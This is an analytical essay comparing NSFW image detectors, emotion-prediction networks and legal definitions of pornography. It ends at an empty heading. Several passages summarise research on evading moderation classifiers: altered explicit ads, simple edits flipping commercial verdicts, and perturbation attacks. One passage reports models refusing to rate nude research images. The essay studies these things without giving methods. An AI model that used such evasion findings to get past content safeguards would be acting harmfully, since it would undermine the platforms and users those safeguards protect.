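Leu and colleagues used only safe pictures, so their audit couldn't measure misses. Qu and colleagues measured both false alarms and misses with UnsafeBench, a set of 10,146 pictures, of which 4,048 are unsafe. They searched a web collection and a gallery of AI-generated pictures for words associated with 11 categories of unsafe content, then labelled the results themselves. Because the safe pictures came from the same searches, many are close to being unsafe, which makes the test harder than sorting ordinary uploads.

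The table gives F1 scores for the sexual category, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Type | Real pictures | AI-generated pictures | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Trained from scratch | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| LAION's detector | Small classifier using CLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| MultiHeaded | Small classifier using CLIP | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | List of concepts | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
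| InstructBLIP | Vision-language model | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language model | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training data probably explains some of the differences between detectors. NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real pictures and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated pictures and did better on them. Many of the generated pictures that detectors missed showed nudity in an artistic style or combined several small pictures in a grid.

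Qu and colleagues count an artistic nude as unsafe if its content is explicit, whereas Riccio and colleagues count artistic nudes as safe. Labelling an explicit nude painting safe could therefore be a miss in the first study and correct in the second. Even the three people who labelled UnsafeBench agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the detectors' errors are presumably on borderline pictures that other people would have labelled as the detector did.

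An F1 score also doesn't show whether a detector misses too much or flags too much. *KidsNanny* reports tests of several rival detectors on 1,054 pictures from UnsafeBench's sexual category. The percentages below are calculated from those results.

| Detector | Unsafe pictures missed | Safe pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 59% | 7% |
| Freepik | 24% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 22% | 51% |
| LlavaGuard | 17% | 25% |
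| ShieldGemma-2 | 6% | about 90% |

LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma-2 are vision-language models trained for moderation. ShieldGemma-2 missed the fewest unsafe pictures, but it hardly distinguished them from the safe ones in this test. Its precision was 65.0%, and flagging every picture would have given 64.8%. It can tell them apart in easier cases, since all the detectors correctly passed about 99% of a separate set of pictures without people. The developers who ran the test had an interest in making their own product look good, and they used the default settings for competing detectors, so a better threshold might have helped some of them.

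Unusual settings cause misses too. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on a varied set of 36,000 synthetic NSFW pictures. Each classifier misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures. The researchers created the set to expose failures, so these rates don't predict how much a detector would miss on an ordinary site. But they suggest that detectors use the surroundings as well as the body, as open_nsfw seemed to do in Goh's experiments with scenery.

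### When score and appeal come apart

People cause some misses deliberately. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues found more than 4,000 explicit advertising images on social media that advertisers had altered so that detectors missed them but they kept their sexual appeal. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues found in *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) that simple edits still change some verdicts from OpenAI, Amazon and Google's commercial services.

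White's prints, by contrast, score high but have no obvious sexual appeal. A detector's score can therefore be high when a picture's appeal is low, or the reverse. On ordinary pictures the two usually go together, because detectors respond to features that tend to accompany nudity and sex.

Yuan and colleagues inferred that the altered pictures still appealed to viewers. They based this on the sexual content that people could still recognize and on the advertisers' need to attract customers, but didn't compare viewers' reactions before and after the changes. Some of the altered pictures may well have been less appealing than the originals, though still appealing enough to attract customers.

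### What vision-language models have improved

On UnsafeBench, the clearest advantage of vision-language models was that they covered more categories. NudeNet handles only nudity, while GPT-4V could judge all 11 categories and had the highest F1 score in most of them. It did much worse on hateful images, with an F1 score of 0.42, and missed some neo-Nazi symbols. For sexual content, GPT-4V beat every conventional detector, but LLaVA and InstructBLIP did no better than the much simpler Stable Diffusion filter. All three vision-language models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

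Qu and colleagues also trained LLaVA on part of UnsafeBench, their own dataset. On the rest, its F1 score was 0.84, against 0.72 for GPT-4V. On five other collections, the two were almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.83. Most of the trained model's advantage therefore seems to come from learning how UnsafeBench's labellers separated safe images from unsafe ones.

The models may also be more robust to tiny perturbations. After a multi-step attack with a budget of 0.01, less than three brightness levels out of 255, the conventional detectors still correctly classified at most 0.3% of the images they had gotten right before. LLaVA still correctly classified 59% to 71% of its images, and the version trained on UnsafeBench about 90%. The 90% figure is somewhat doubtful because the training didn't include any attacks, and a stronger attack might lower it.

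Detectors are also weak at reading text in pictures. In *KidsNanny*'s test, LlavaGuard caught only 14 of 25 unsafe pictures whose sexual meaning was mainly in words. The sample is small, but the result fits the breast cancer case, where the important information was also in the text.

Results from Alecci and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues suggest that using a larger model doesn't remove the older weaknesses. For instance, simple edits changed some of the verdicts from OpenAI's moderation service, even though it is built on GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues claim only that NVIDIA's August 2026 moderator is "broadly competitive" with more specialized models.

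### Whether human review is enough

Operators can reply that a detector doesn't have to be right about every picture if people check its flags. Amazon told the Guardian that its service returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and doesn't decide whether a picture is appropriate. A reviewer would then need only a few seconds to correct the detector's mistake about *Mustard Dream*. People also seem to be better judges. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared human reviewers with vision-language models on brand safety (keeping advertisements away from unsuitable material), and the humans had higher F1 scores in every category. A detector with a low average error could save reviewers most of the work.

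This is a good reply for false alarms if somebody reviews the picture before the platform acts on it. It doesn't help with misses, because a picture that the detector passes never reaches the reviewers unless a viewer reports it.

A low average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups. On the audited web pictures, LAION's detector had an overall false-alarm rate of 7.5%. If a site received equal numbers of acceptable pictures of women and men, and the detector flagged them at the rates the audit found for each group, about 97% of the false alarms would be pictures of women. Even if reviewers cleared every false alarm, acceptable pictures of women would still be sent for review 28 times as often as those of men.

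Platforms can also use a score to limit who sees a picture without telling the person who posted it, who may then never learn that there is a decision to appeal. The Guardian journalists posted their two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, and in an hour the photograph of the women got 8 views while the photograph of the men got 655. Two posts are too few to establish that a detector caused the difference, and LinkedIn said that it combines automated techniques with expert review and reports from members.

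Other filters involve no reviewer. The Stable Diffusion filter blacks out a picture automatically, and nobody can check every picture that a filter removes from a dataset of billions. The web pictures in Leu and colleagues' audit included 1.75 times as many pictures of men as of women. Filtering them with LAION's detector would raise that ratio to about 2.1, leaving even fewer pictures of women for training a model.

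## Predicting the emotion a picture evokes

Yuan and colleagues didn't ask viewers how the altered advertisements made them feel. But psychologists have asked people to rate how they feel about many kinds of pictures, from puppies and landscapes to corpses and nudes. Researchers can use these ratings to test directly how well a picture's content predicts the response it evokes.

### Asking people how a picture makes them feel

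In a typical study, people look at pictures one at a time and rate their feelings on two standard numbered scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and affective arousal is how activating it is. Emory University's *How the Brain Charts Emotion in a Map-like Way* (2026) describes arousal as the intensity of bodily reactions, such as a racing heart. The two can vary separately. A photograph of a grave and one of a lunging dog may be equally unpleasant, but the dog will usually be more arousing.

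Affective arousal is how stimulated a viewer feels, whether or not the feeling is sexual. On a common nine-point version of the scale, 1 means completely relaxed and 9 means completely stimulated. The dog and an erotic photograph could both score 8, so the score doesn't distinguish sexual excitement from other kinds.

Researchers mostly use the same few sets of pictures so that they can compare results. The oldest set described here is the International Affective Picture System (IAPS). *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) used 692 IAPS pictures, each rated by 60 people, and 504 from the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS), each rated by about 40. The Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS) has 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes. A total of 822 people rated the OASIS pictures' valence or affective arousal, giving each picture roughly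 100 ratings on each scale.

In some studies, viewers also rate pictures on named emotions. For IAPS and NAPS, these are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Viewers can't report an emotion that isn't on the list. One IAPS picture of two nude men has a high average rating for surprise, and Nowicki and colleagues suspect this was partly because raters had no better option, such as sexual arousal.

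Researchers normally try to predict a picture's average rating across all raters. One person's rating depends partly on mood, taste and the previous picture, but much of this variation cancels out in the average.

### A network that sorts pictures by emotion

In *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) adapted AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, to sort pictures into 20 emotion categories. They called the result EmoNet and tested it on more than 25,000 images and film clips.

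Sexual desire is one of the 20 categories. According to the CU Boulder news article *A computer system that knows how you feel* (2019), EmoNet identified photographs that evoke craving or sexual desire with more than 95% accuracy. EmoNet was reliable on 11 of the categories and had more trouble with awe, confusion and surprise.

The score for sexual desire may mostly reflect what the pictures show rather than how viewers react to them. The test pictures included erotic photographs, and if those were the ones labelled "sexual desire", a program that only recognized naked bodies would have scored well. To separate content from reaction, researchers would need nudes that don't arouse most viewers, such as medical photographs, and pictures of clothed people that do.

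Some of EmoNet's other answers look like simple associations. A black screen produced "anxiety" and red produced "craving". Puppies produced "amusement", but two puppies together produced "romance". Such associations can be useful. EmoNet correctly sorted film clips into romantic comedies, action films and horror films three-quarters of the time, although it wasn't designed to recognize genres.

In *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel and colleagues also predicted ratings of pleasantness and excitement by combining EmoNet's features for specific emotions. For example, a mixture of disgust, horror, sadness and fear predicted that people would find a picture both unpleasant and arousing. The paper suggests that valence and affective arousal may be built from such specific responses, whereas psychologists often assume the reverse.

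If that is right, two numbers can't fully describe a feeling. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* tested this using viewers' physical responses instead of their ratings. People watched videos chosen to evoke sexual desire, disgust, fear, amusement or no particular emotion, while ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras recorded their faces for signs of changing blood flow. The study concludes that the facial patterns for specific emotions can't be reduced to valence and arousal.

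### Networks that never trained on emotions

EmoNet learned from emotion labels. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 180 networks without that training could predict feelings. Most were built for visual tasks such as recognizing objects.

The researchers ran each OASIS picture through a network, which they left unchanged throughout, and recorded the features that one layer computed. If a layer had very many features, they compressed them to 5,830 numbers. They then predicted the picture's average rating with a weighted sum of the features, like the score in the four-pixel cat classifier. They chose the weights using 899 pictures and their human ratings, predicted the rating of the one left over, and repeated this until every picture had a prediction. Because there could be more weights than pictures, they also penalized large weights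 to keep the formula from simply reproducing the ratings it was fitted to.

The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the real ratings, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For affective arousal, the correlation averaged 0.688 across 72 object-recognition networks. Squaring this gives 0.473, so the predictions accounted for about 47% of the variance, which measures how much the average ratings differ from picture to picture.

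Even an ideal predictor would fall short of 100%, because another group of raters would give slightly different averages. This limit is the noise ceiling. To estimate it, Conwell and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves 10,000 times and correlated the halves' averages, with a correction because each half contains fewer people. The resulting reliability was 0.963 for affective arousal. Dividing one square by the other gives the share of *explainable* variance that the networks captured:

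0.688² / 0.963² = 0.473 / 0.927 ≈ 0.51.

The table gives the same calculation for all three OASIS ratings. The last column shows how closely a typical person's ratings followed the average of everyone else's.

| Rating | Networks' average correlation | Reliability | Explainable variance captured | Typical person's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective arousal | 0.688 | 0.963 | 51% | 0.481 |
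| Valence | 0.663 | 0.992 | 45% | 0.643 |
| Beauty | 0.746 | 0.989 | 57% | 0.752 |

The networks matched the group's affective arousal ratings better than 78% of individual people did. The comparison favors the networks, because the researchers had fitted the formula to the group's average, while the people were reporting their own feelings.

One could also argue for dividing by the reliability itself, since it is already a share of variance. This would lower the result for affective arousal from 51% to 49%, and from 61% to 52% for a second set of pictures with less consistent beauty ratings. The researchers reported the score of each network's best layer, and choosing that layer on the same pictures may have raised the scores slightly.

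Newer and larger networks did better. The best purely visual network, trained to recognize objects in 14 million images, captured about 73% of the explainable variance, averaged over the three OASIS ratings and the beauty ratings of the second set. CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, reached 87%. But it had trained on 400 million pairs, and a caption like "a picture of a beautiful sunset" already contains a reaction. Among networks trained on the same pictures, learning from captions alone gave at most a small advantage over learning from the pictures alone.

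Networks always predicted emotion better after training than with random weights, and the best predictions usually came from the deepest layers, which respond to whole objects and scenes. Networks trained on the same images without any labels did as well as those trained to name the objects.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found units in one object-recognition network that responded most strongly to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. They added a final layer to recognize unpleasant IAPS pictures. Switching off the "unpleasant" units in one layer cut the network's F1 score on this task from 0.62 to as low as 0.13, while switching off the same number of random units had almost no effect. The pictures were in greyscale, so colour can't explain the result.

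Conwell and colleagues conclude that seeing may shape feeling more than many psychological theories suggest. Their results don't establish this, because a model can predict a feeling without reproducing what causes it. Features that identify a coffin would help predict sadness whether the sadness begins in the visual system or in what the viewer knows about funerals. But an NSFW detector only has to predict the response, not explain it, and the evidence that content predicts the average response is strong.

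Among the OASIS categories, the average correlation between predictions and ratings was highest for scenes, at 0.756, and lowest for people, at 0.608. In the second set, it was 0.884 for the beauty of faces but only 0.451 for the beauty of art, which people also disagreed about most. Formulas fitted to one kind of picture didn't always work on others. One fitted to the beauty of faces had an average correlation of only 0.055 with beauty ratings of OASIS pictures.

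### When the people and the setting disagree

Pictures of people are difficult partly because the people and their surroundings can suggest opposite feelings. Yargholi, Mertens and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Valence of the scene context, not the people in the scene*, using pictures of scenes such as people laughing at a funeral.

*Assessing the Alignment of Popular CNNs to the Brain for Valence Appraisal* (Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, describes the 48 pictures in more detail. The people and the setting match in half of them, as with happy guests at a wedding, and clash in the other half, as with children playing in a war zone. Fifty people rated the valence of the people, the setting and the picture as a whole.

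Mertens and colleagues took 14 versions of well-known convolutional networks and retrained only the last layer of each to predict whether a picture was pleasant or unpleasant, using about 22,500 other photographs of people, labelled as whole pictures. The predictions generally agreed with the human ratings on the matching pictures, but on the clashing ones they tended to match the setting rather than the people.

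Some of this follows from the design, because when the people and the setting have opposite valence, a network that follows one must go against the other. But the networks could have followed either, and they mostly followed the setting, even though their training labels covered the whole picture. They had probably learned a shortcut. In ordinary photographs, happy people are usually in pleasant settings, so a network can get most answers right from the setting alone.

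Brain scans of 22 people who rated the same pictures show a similar division. Activity in early visual areas reflected only the valence of the setting, while activity in later areas also reflected the valence of the people. *Alignment of human behavior, brain, and AI models*, a preprint on the same question, concludes that visual processing captures the basic emotional associations of objects and settings, but more processing is needed when the social situation contradicts them.

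These results don't overturn those of Conwell and colleagues, because the researchers made the clashing pictures to break a pattern that usually holds, used only 24 of them, and tested old, fairly small networks. But the results show how a system with a good average score could fail specifically on pictures whose obvious associations are misleading.

Not all models have this weakness. Yargholi and colleagues found that advanced models combining images and text partly captured the valence of the people as well as the setting. *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception* reports that further training on human judgements of social videos shifted models' focus from the background to the people and their actions. The training also made valence easier to predict from the models' features.

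### What the viewer brings to the picture

On one influential view, people construct an emotion from what they see, the state of their body, and what they expect, so a picture alone can't determine the response. *Seeing Through Feeling* (Vukosav, Zuber and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the viewer's own state influences the response. People with depression, for example, are more likely than others to interpret a neutral face as sad and to rate faces, but not landscapes, as unattractive.

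Average ratings can still be predicted accurately because averaging removes much of the effect of individual moods. When Conwell and colleagues tried to predict single viewers' ratings, the average correlation was only about 0.4.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the situation, but a rating study keeps the situation nearly the same for every picture. All the raters have agreed to take part and know their task is to judge pictures. Since the situation hardly varies, it can't explain much of the difference between ratings, and nearly all of that difference is attributed to the pictures. The same people might respond differently if they saw the pictures on a colleague's screen. The 73% figure therefore applies to study conditions, and content could explain less in daily life. This is a serious limitation for NSFW detection, where the viewer's surroundings also matter.

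### Asking a vision-language model

Researchers can show a vision-language model a picture and ask how an average person would feel, without having to fit a formula to human ratings. Nowicki and colleagues tested 16 such models this way, most of them in 2025 and the newest in March 2026. They used IAPS, NAPS and LAI-GAI, a set of 480 AI-generated pictures, each rated by 50 to 70 people.

First, each model had to name the emotion that people rated highest on average for each picture. The best F1 scores were 0.69 on IAPS, 0.84 on NAPS and 0.75 on LAI-GAI, which had 12 emotions to choose from instead of six. The models did worst on anger and surprise, but the anger scores are uncertain because anger was the top emotion for only 22 IAPS pictures and seven NAPS pictures.

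Seven models then rated the pictures on the same scales people had used. Each model rated every picture 50 times, with some randomness, to imitate a group of raters. The table shows how each model's average ratings correlated with people's.

| Picture set | Valence, average of seven models | Affective arousal, average of seven models | Affective arousal, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
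| NAPS | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| LAI-GAI | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

(LAI-GAI has separate scales for positive and negative feelings, and the figure was 0.96 for both.)

Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the seven, had the best overall results. Affective arousal is hard to predict partly because people agree on it less. On LAI-GAI, ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.69, compared with 0.98 or more for positive and negative feelings. But lower agreement doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since Gemini 3 Flash reached only 0.39, while a much smaller open model, InternVL 3.5 8B, reached 0.56.

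The low scores for affective arousal are surprising, because Conwell and colleagues' networks predicted it slightly better than valence. The two studies used different pictures and different methods. Conwell and colleagues fitted their formula to hundreds of human ratings, so it could adapt to the way people used the scale, whereas the vision-language models had only a short definition. Nowicki and colleagues note that the term is broad and may cover bodily activation, alertness and energy, among other things. The pictures may therefore contain more information about affective arousal than the models' answers suggest.

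The models also tended to exaggerate. Their ratings of affective arousal on IAPS were off by an average of two points on the nine-point scale. Telling Google's Gemma 3 27B to use the top of the scale sparingly reduced its average error across all IAPS scales from 1.41 to 1.17 points, but the same instruction made a Qwen model slightly worse. Telling the models to rate what a viewer would feel, not the emotion that people in the picture displayed, barely changed the results, so the models probably weren't confusing the two very often.

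She, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with intensity when they tested 23 vision-language models in *AICA-Bench*. About 72% of the errors in identifying emotions were about intensity, such as confusing amusement with contentment, and 28% were about whether the emotion was positive or negative. Covering the faces in 500 pictures lowered performance by 11.1%, even though the researchers had kept only pictures whose emotion was still recognizable from the rest of the scene. Some decline was to be expected, because the benchmark covers both expressed and evoked emotion, and a face is good evidence of expressed emotion.

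Nowicki and colleagues gave two models each rater's age, gender and country, along with the rater's mood before seeing the picture. This had small and inconsistent effects on the models' predictions, and adding only age, gender and country often made them worse. The study was only a pilot, with one set of pictures.

*GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) takes a more positive view. This master's thesis compared the model's answers with reports from 519 people. The results of Nowicki and colleagues support the thesis's positive view for valence, but not yet for affective arousal.

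### The gap for sexual pictures

Content predicts average valence well for everyday photographs, but there is much less evidence for the pictures that NSFW detectors are meant to find. She and colleagues had annotators remove NSFW images from their test. In Nowicki and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 34 IAPS pictures, all showing nudity or erotic scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 58 from IAPS and 30 from the other two sets, including pictures of severe injuries. The scores for these two models therefore leave out many of the most relevant pictures.

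The newer models from both companies refused no pictures, which allows a rough comparison between the pictures an older model refused and the rest. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.685 for naming the main emotion on all 692 IAPS pictures, and 0.718 without the 58 that the older Gemini had refused. The model must have done far worse on those 58 than on the rest for so few pictures to lower the score that much. They include both sexual and gory pictures, so it isn't clear which kind was harder.

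Part of the problem may be that none of the three picture sets in the study includes sexual desire among its emotions. LAI-GAI includes craving, but its definition is about food. A model that correctly predicted desire would have had to choose another emotion, such as happiness or surprise, and would have been marked wrong if the human raters had chosen a different one.

*The Brain Activation-Based Sexual Image Classifier (BASIC)* (2021), a brain-imaging study, notes that sexual pictures have positive valence ratings in IAPS, but that research on sexual desire and arousal finds a more complicated relationship with positive and negative feelings. A positive average could include ratings from people who enjoyed the picture and from others who were uncomfortable.

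The scale closest to what a moderator might want is LAI-GAI's rating of how strongly a picture makes people want to avoid it. The seven models predicted this rating with an average correlation of 0.94, but only on pictures that researchers had generated to evoke other emotions. Even this scale doesn't measure whether people would object to seeing the picture at work. Someone could rate a nude as pleasant and feel no urge to avoid it, but still not want it on an office screen.

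## Whether a detector keyed to viewers' reactions would do better

Ratings of pleasantness don't show whether people would mind a picture at work, but a builder could ask them. A few hundred people could rate each training picture by how much they would mind having it on a screen that colleagues can see. A network could then learn to predict the average rating, and nobody would have to write a list of body parts.

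The argument for a detector keyed to viewers' reactions is that NSFW was a warning about reactions from the start, so a list of depicted content is only a proxy for them. If Hive's staff misjudged which content people mind, or if tastes have changed since, viewers' answers would correct the list. The idea is at least feasible, since networks already predict the average response to everyday photographs well.

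### Four kinds of picture and a hallway

The table compares two hypothetical flawless detectors, one trained on a list of explicit content and the other on how sexually aroused viewers report feeling. They would agree on most pictures and differ on those that are explicit but not arousing, or the reverse.

| Picture | Explicit | Sexually arousing to most viewers | Content detector | Arousal detector |
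|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcore pornography | Yes | Yes | Flags | Flags |
| Surgical photograph of genitals | Yes | No | Flags, unless its rules exempt medicine | Passes |
| Clothed model in a seductive pose | No | Yes | Passes, unless its rules cover poses | Flags |
| Bowl of fruit | No | No | Passes | Passes |

The builder of a detector trained on viewers' reactions has to choose which reaction to use, and different choices can give the same picture opposite labels. The arousal detector passes the surgical photograph without a special rule for medicine. But few people want to see surgery on a colleague's screen. If the builder had instead asked viewers how much they would mind the picture, many would have said "a lot" out of disgust, and a detector trained on those answers would flag it.

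The arousal detector flags the picture of the clothed model, which a list of body parts would miss, and an office manager might well want that. But viewers can also be aroused by a picture of someone who is only out for a run. Margaret Mitchell suspected that some detectors rate women exercising as racy because of male labellers' reactions. If so, a content detector's labels are at fault, but a detector meant to predict those men's reactions would be correct to give the same rating.

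The hallway photograph is harder to score because the reaction to it changes within seconds. A viewer may be embarrassed at first, then amused once the walls and floor become clear. Raters could give it a high score after a brief glimpse but would probably give it a low one after a longer look. It isn't obvious which score is right, since the person at the desk has time to look again but a colleague walking past may only glimpse it.

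Elsayed and colleagues point out that if a mistake meant any departure from what people answer, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, since their answers would be right by definition. Similarly, a viewer who flinches at the hallway has misread the picture but isn't wrong about having flinched. A builder who trained a detector on first reactions could count a flag on the hallway as correct even if the detector's scores were exactly the same as before, because only the definition of an error would have changed.

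### How law and philosophy mix the two

Lawmakers have had to define sexual material for much longer than engineers have, and they have rarely relied on content or reactions alone.

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't cover obscene material. The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about five explicit advertising brochures that arrived unrequested at a restaurant in Newport Beach. The manager opened the envelope with his mother, and they complained to the police. Under the test, a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

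- An average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, which the California law in the case described as shameful or morbid.
- It shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- As a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

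The first condition depends on how an imaginary person would respond. The second combines a list of depicted acts with a judgement about offensiveness. The third depends on whether the work has serious value, rather than on what it shows or how it makes viewers feel. The U.S. Supreme Court added that the First Amendment protects works of serious value whether or not most people approve of their ideas, and it gave medical textbooks as an example of material that has to be graphic.

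Of the four pictures, only the hardcore pornography could be obscene under the test, and only if the work had no serious value. The surgical photograph has scientific value, and the clothed model isn't engaged in sexual conduct. Obscenity is a much narrower category than NSFW, but the test is still instructive because it requires all its conditions to be met, so a strong reaction alone can never make a work obscene.

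*Miller* is still in force after more than fifty years. Senator Mike Lee has proposed a new definition of obscenity. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act*, a picture would be obscene if it appeals to prurient interest, shows sexual acts with the objective to arouse, and lacks serious value. This would replace *Miller*'s test of offensiveness with a test of the maker's purpose. In 2026, 404 Media described the bill as stalled.

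UK law already defines pornography by its purpose. Under the *Online Safety Act* of 2023, content is pornographic if its nature makes it reasonable to assume that it was made "solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal". Ofcom, the regulator, gave the same definition in *Freedom of Information request* (2025), a reply to a member of the public. The definition matters in practice because services that host pornography have had to use serious age checks since July 2025, as PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) explains.

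Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether anyone is aroused. A clumsy attempt at pornography counts even if every viewer laughs, while a surgical photograph that happens to arouse somebody does not. The picture of the clothed model might count, depending on why the photographer took it.

Since pixels don't reliably show a purpose, the British regulator Ofcom advises services to consider context as well as the picture. Its *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) lists hashtags, comments, who shared the material and in which group. It warns that an image that seems harmless on its own may count as harmful once a service considers the accompanying hashtags or songs.

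The philosophical paper *What Is Pornography?* (Rea, 2001) argues that neither purpose nor effect can define pornography. Rea tests purpose by imagining a computer that studies an island's tastes and starts publishing a magazine much like *Penthouse*. Its owner wants only profit and never looks at the magazine. Nobody intends to arouse anyone, yet the magazine is surely pornographic. (The British definition may survive this example, since it depends on what one could reasonably assume from the content.) Rea rejects effect because generations of boys have used the *Sears* catalogue for arousal without turning it into pornography.

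Rea proposes a definition in two parts. A person treats something as pornography if:

1. it communicates something, as a picture, a text or a performance does;
2. the person wants its content to arouse or gratify them sexually;
3. they aren't looking because they think the material is meant to create intimacy with the person it shows; and
4. without the sexual motive, they would have little desire to look.

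Something *is* pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will treat it as pornography. So if people on another imaginary island use magazines of shoe photographs the way others use *Penthouse*, those magazines are pornography.

Rea's definition of pornography applies to particular copies of a picture. A nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe appeared in a calendar in the late 1940s and again in *Life* in October 1996. Rea counts the calendar copies as pornography if people could expect most buyers to use them that way, and the *Life* copies as not pornography. No program that receives only pixels could tell the two apart. Measuring viewers' reactions wouldn't settle it either, because the definition depends on how the intended audience can be expected to use a copy, not on who actually sees it or what they feel.

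This account of pornography is persuasive, but NSFW is a different category. A colleague who glimpses the Monroe photograph on a screen sees a nude, whichever magazine it came from. The legal and philosophical definitions are consistent with the proposal's main claim that such labels are partly about viewers' reactions, but they also suggest that an operator will usually need to know more than how viewers react.

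### Whose reaction counts

Rating studies ask about the viewer's own feelings, but those may not be the ones that matter. The philosopher Jack Weinstein argues in a blog post that people mainly object to being seen looking at nudity, or to seeing others aroused by it, rather than to looking at it themselves. On this view, the relevant response is an onlooker's, or the viewer's embarrassment at being watched.

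Weinstein thinks an arousing picture shouldn't carry the NSFW label if it is art, because art may provoke fear or disgust and he sees no good reason to exclude desire. A commenter objects that changing a label doesn't change a workplace's norms. The commenter is right that employers will still apply those norms to employees, though Weinstein may be right that they shouldn't. A network trained on today's reactions would learn the existing norms, so it would label arousing art NSFW.

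The U.S. Supreme Court based its obscenity test on the average person, so that neither a very sensitive viewer nor a totally insensitive one sets the standard. It also let juries apply local standards, since people in Maine or Mississippi needn't accept what Las Vegas tolerates. The standard can also depend on the audience's age. In June 2025 the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on certain websites with material that is obscene to minors, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. A detector trained on one pool of adult raters would apply that pool's average regardless of viewers' location or age.

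An average rating can also match no one's actual reaction. If half the raters wouldn't mind a picture at all (1 out of 7) and half would mind it extremely (7 out of 7), the average is 4, the same as if everyone had minded it moderately. *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli* (Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in the valence and affective arousal of 150 people shown abstract computer-generated images. For some images, one group of viewers was calm and pleased, while the other was activated and displeased. A better training label would be the share of people who would mind a picture, or the whole spread of answers.

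Viewers' reactions vary partly with age. Ridoy and colleagues compared younger and older people's ratings of the OASIS pictures, 54 of which were both "sensitive" and pleasant on average. Most of the 54 showed nudity or erotic scenes. Raters aged 60 or over scored the 54 pictures 0.44 points higher on a seven-point valence scale than young raters did. When prompted to answer as an older adult, all 17 vision-language models in the study lowered their ratings instead, by 0.85 points on average. Many of the models were recent, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

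Only 25 older people had rated valence, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. But the models' error is large and consistent, and it looks like a stereotype. Telling models to avoid stereotypes, or to criticize and revise their answers, didn't help, but giving them human ratings of other pictures did. One model given those ratings predicted the direction of the age difference correctly for 85% of new pictures. A simple rule based only on how pleasant a picture was got 94% right, because older raters tended to rate pleasant pictures higher and unpleasant ones lower than young raters did. On 113 sensitive pictures of things like violence and injury, older raters' scores were 0.23 points lower.

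An operator who serves older users therefore can't learn how they react by asking a model to imagine it. But even the human ratings measure only pleasantness.

Researchers disagree more about whether men's and women's brains respond differently to sexual material. Mitricheva, Kimura and colleagues (2019), in *Neural substrates of sexual arousal are not sex dependent*, pooled 61 imaging studies with 1,850 participants and found no significant difference between men and women in which brain regions responded to sexual pictures and films. Whether participants saw pictures or films affected the response more than their sex did.

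Putkinen, Nazari-Farsani and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Pattern recognition reveals sex-dependent neural substrates of sexual perception*. They scanned the brains of 91 people and trained a program to predict each person's sex from the brain's response to sexual material. The program was correct for 76% of people with film clips and 64% with pictures, compared with 50% by chance. A program trained on responses to the films also worked on responses to the pictures, and vice versa.

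The difference in method may explain the conflict. Most of the pooled studies had scanned only men or only women. Putkinen and colleagues point out that combining such studies can show that a region responds more consistently in one sex, but can easily miss that it responds more strongly. They compared men and women directly, but they used mainstream pornography, which men watch more, and didn't check that it was equally arousing for both groups. Some of the difference in brain activity may therefore only reflect how much people liked it. The program also misjudged the sex of more than a third of people from their responses to the pictures, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

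This dispute matters less for a detector than it seems, because neither team denies that men's and women's reports can differ. Mitricheva and colleagues say the limited differences found in earlier research are in people's subjective ratings. In Putkinen and colleagues' questionnaire, men reported more sexual arousal and joy from pornography than women did, and less shame. Detectors would learn from reports like these, so a builder who recruited mostly men would get different labels from one who recruited mostly women, whatever the scans show.

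### Whether it would stop adversarial examples

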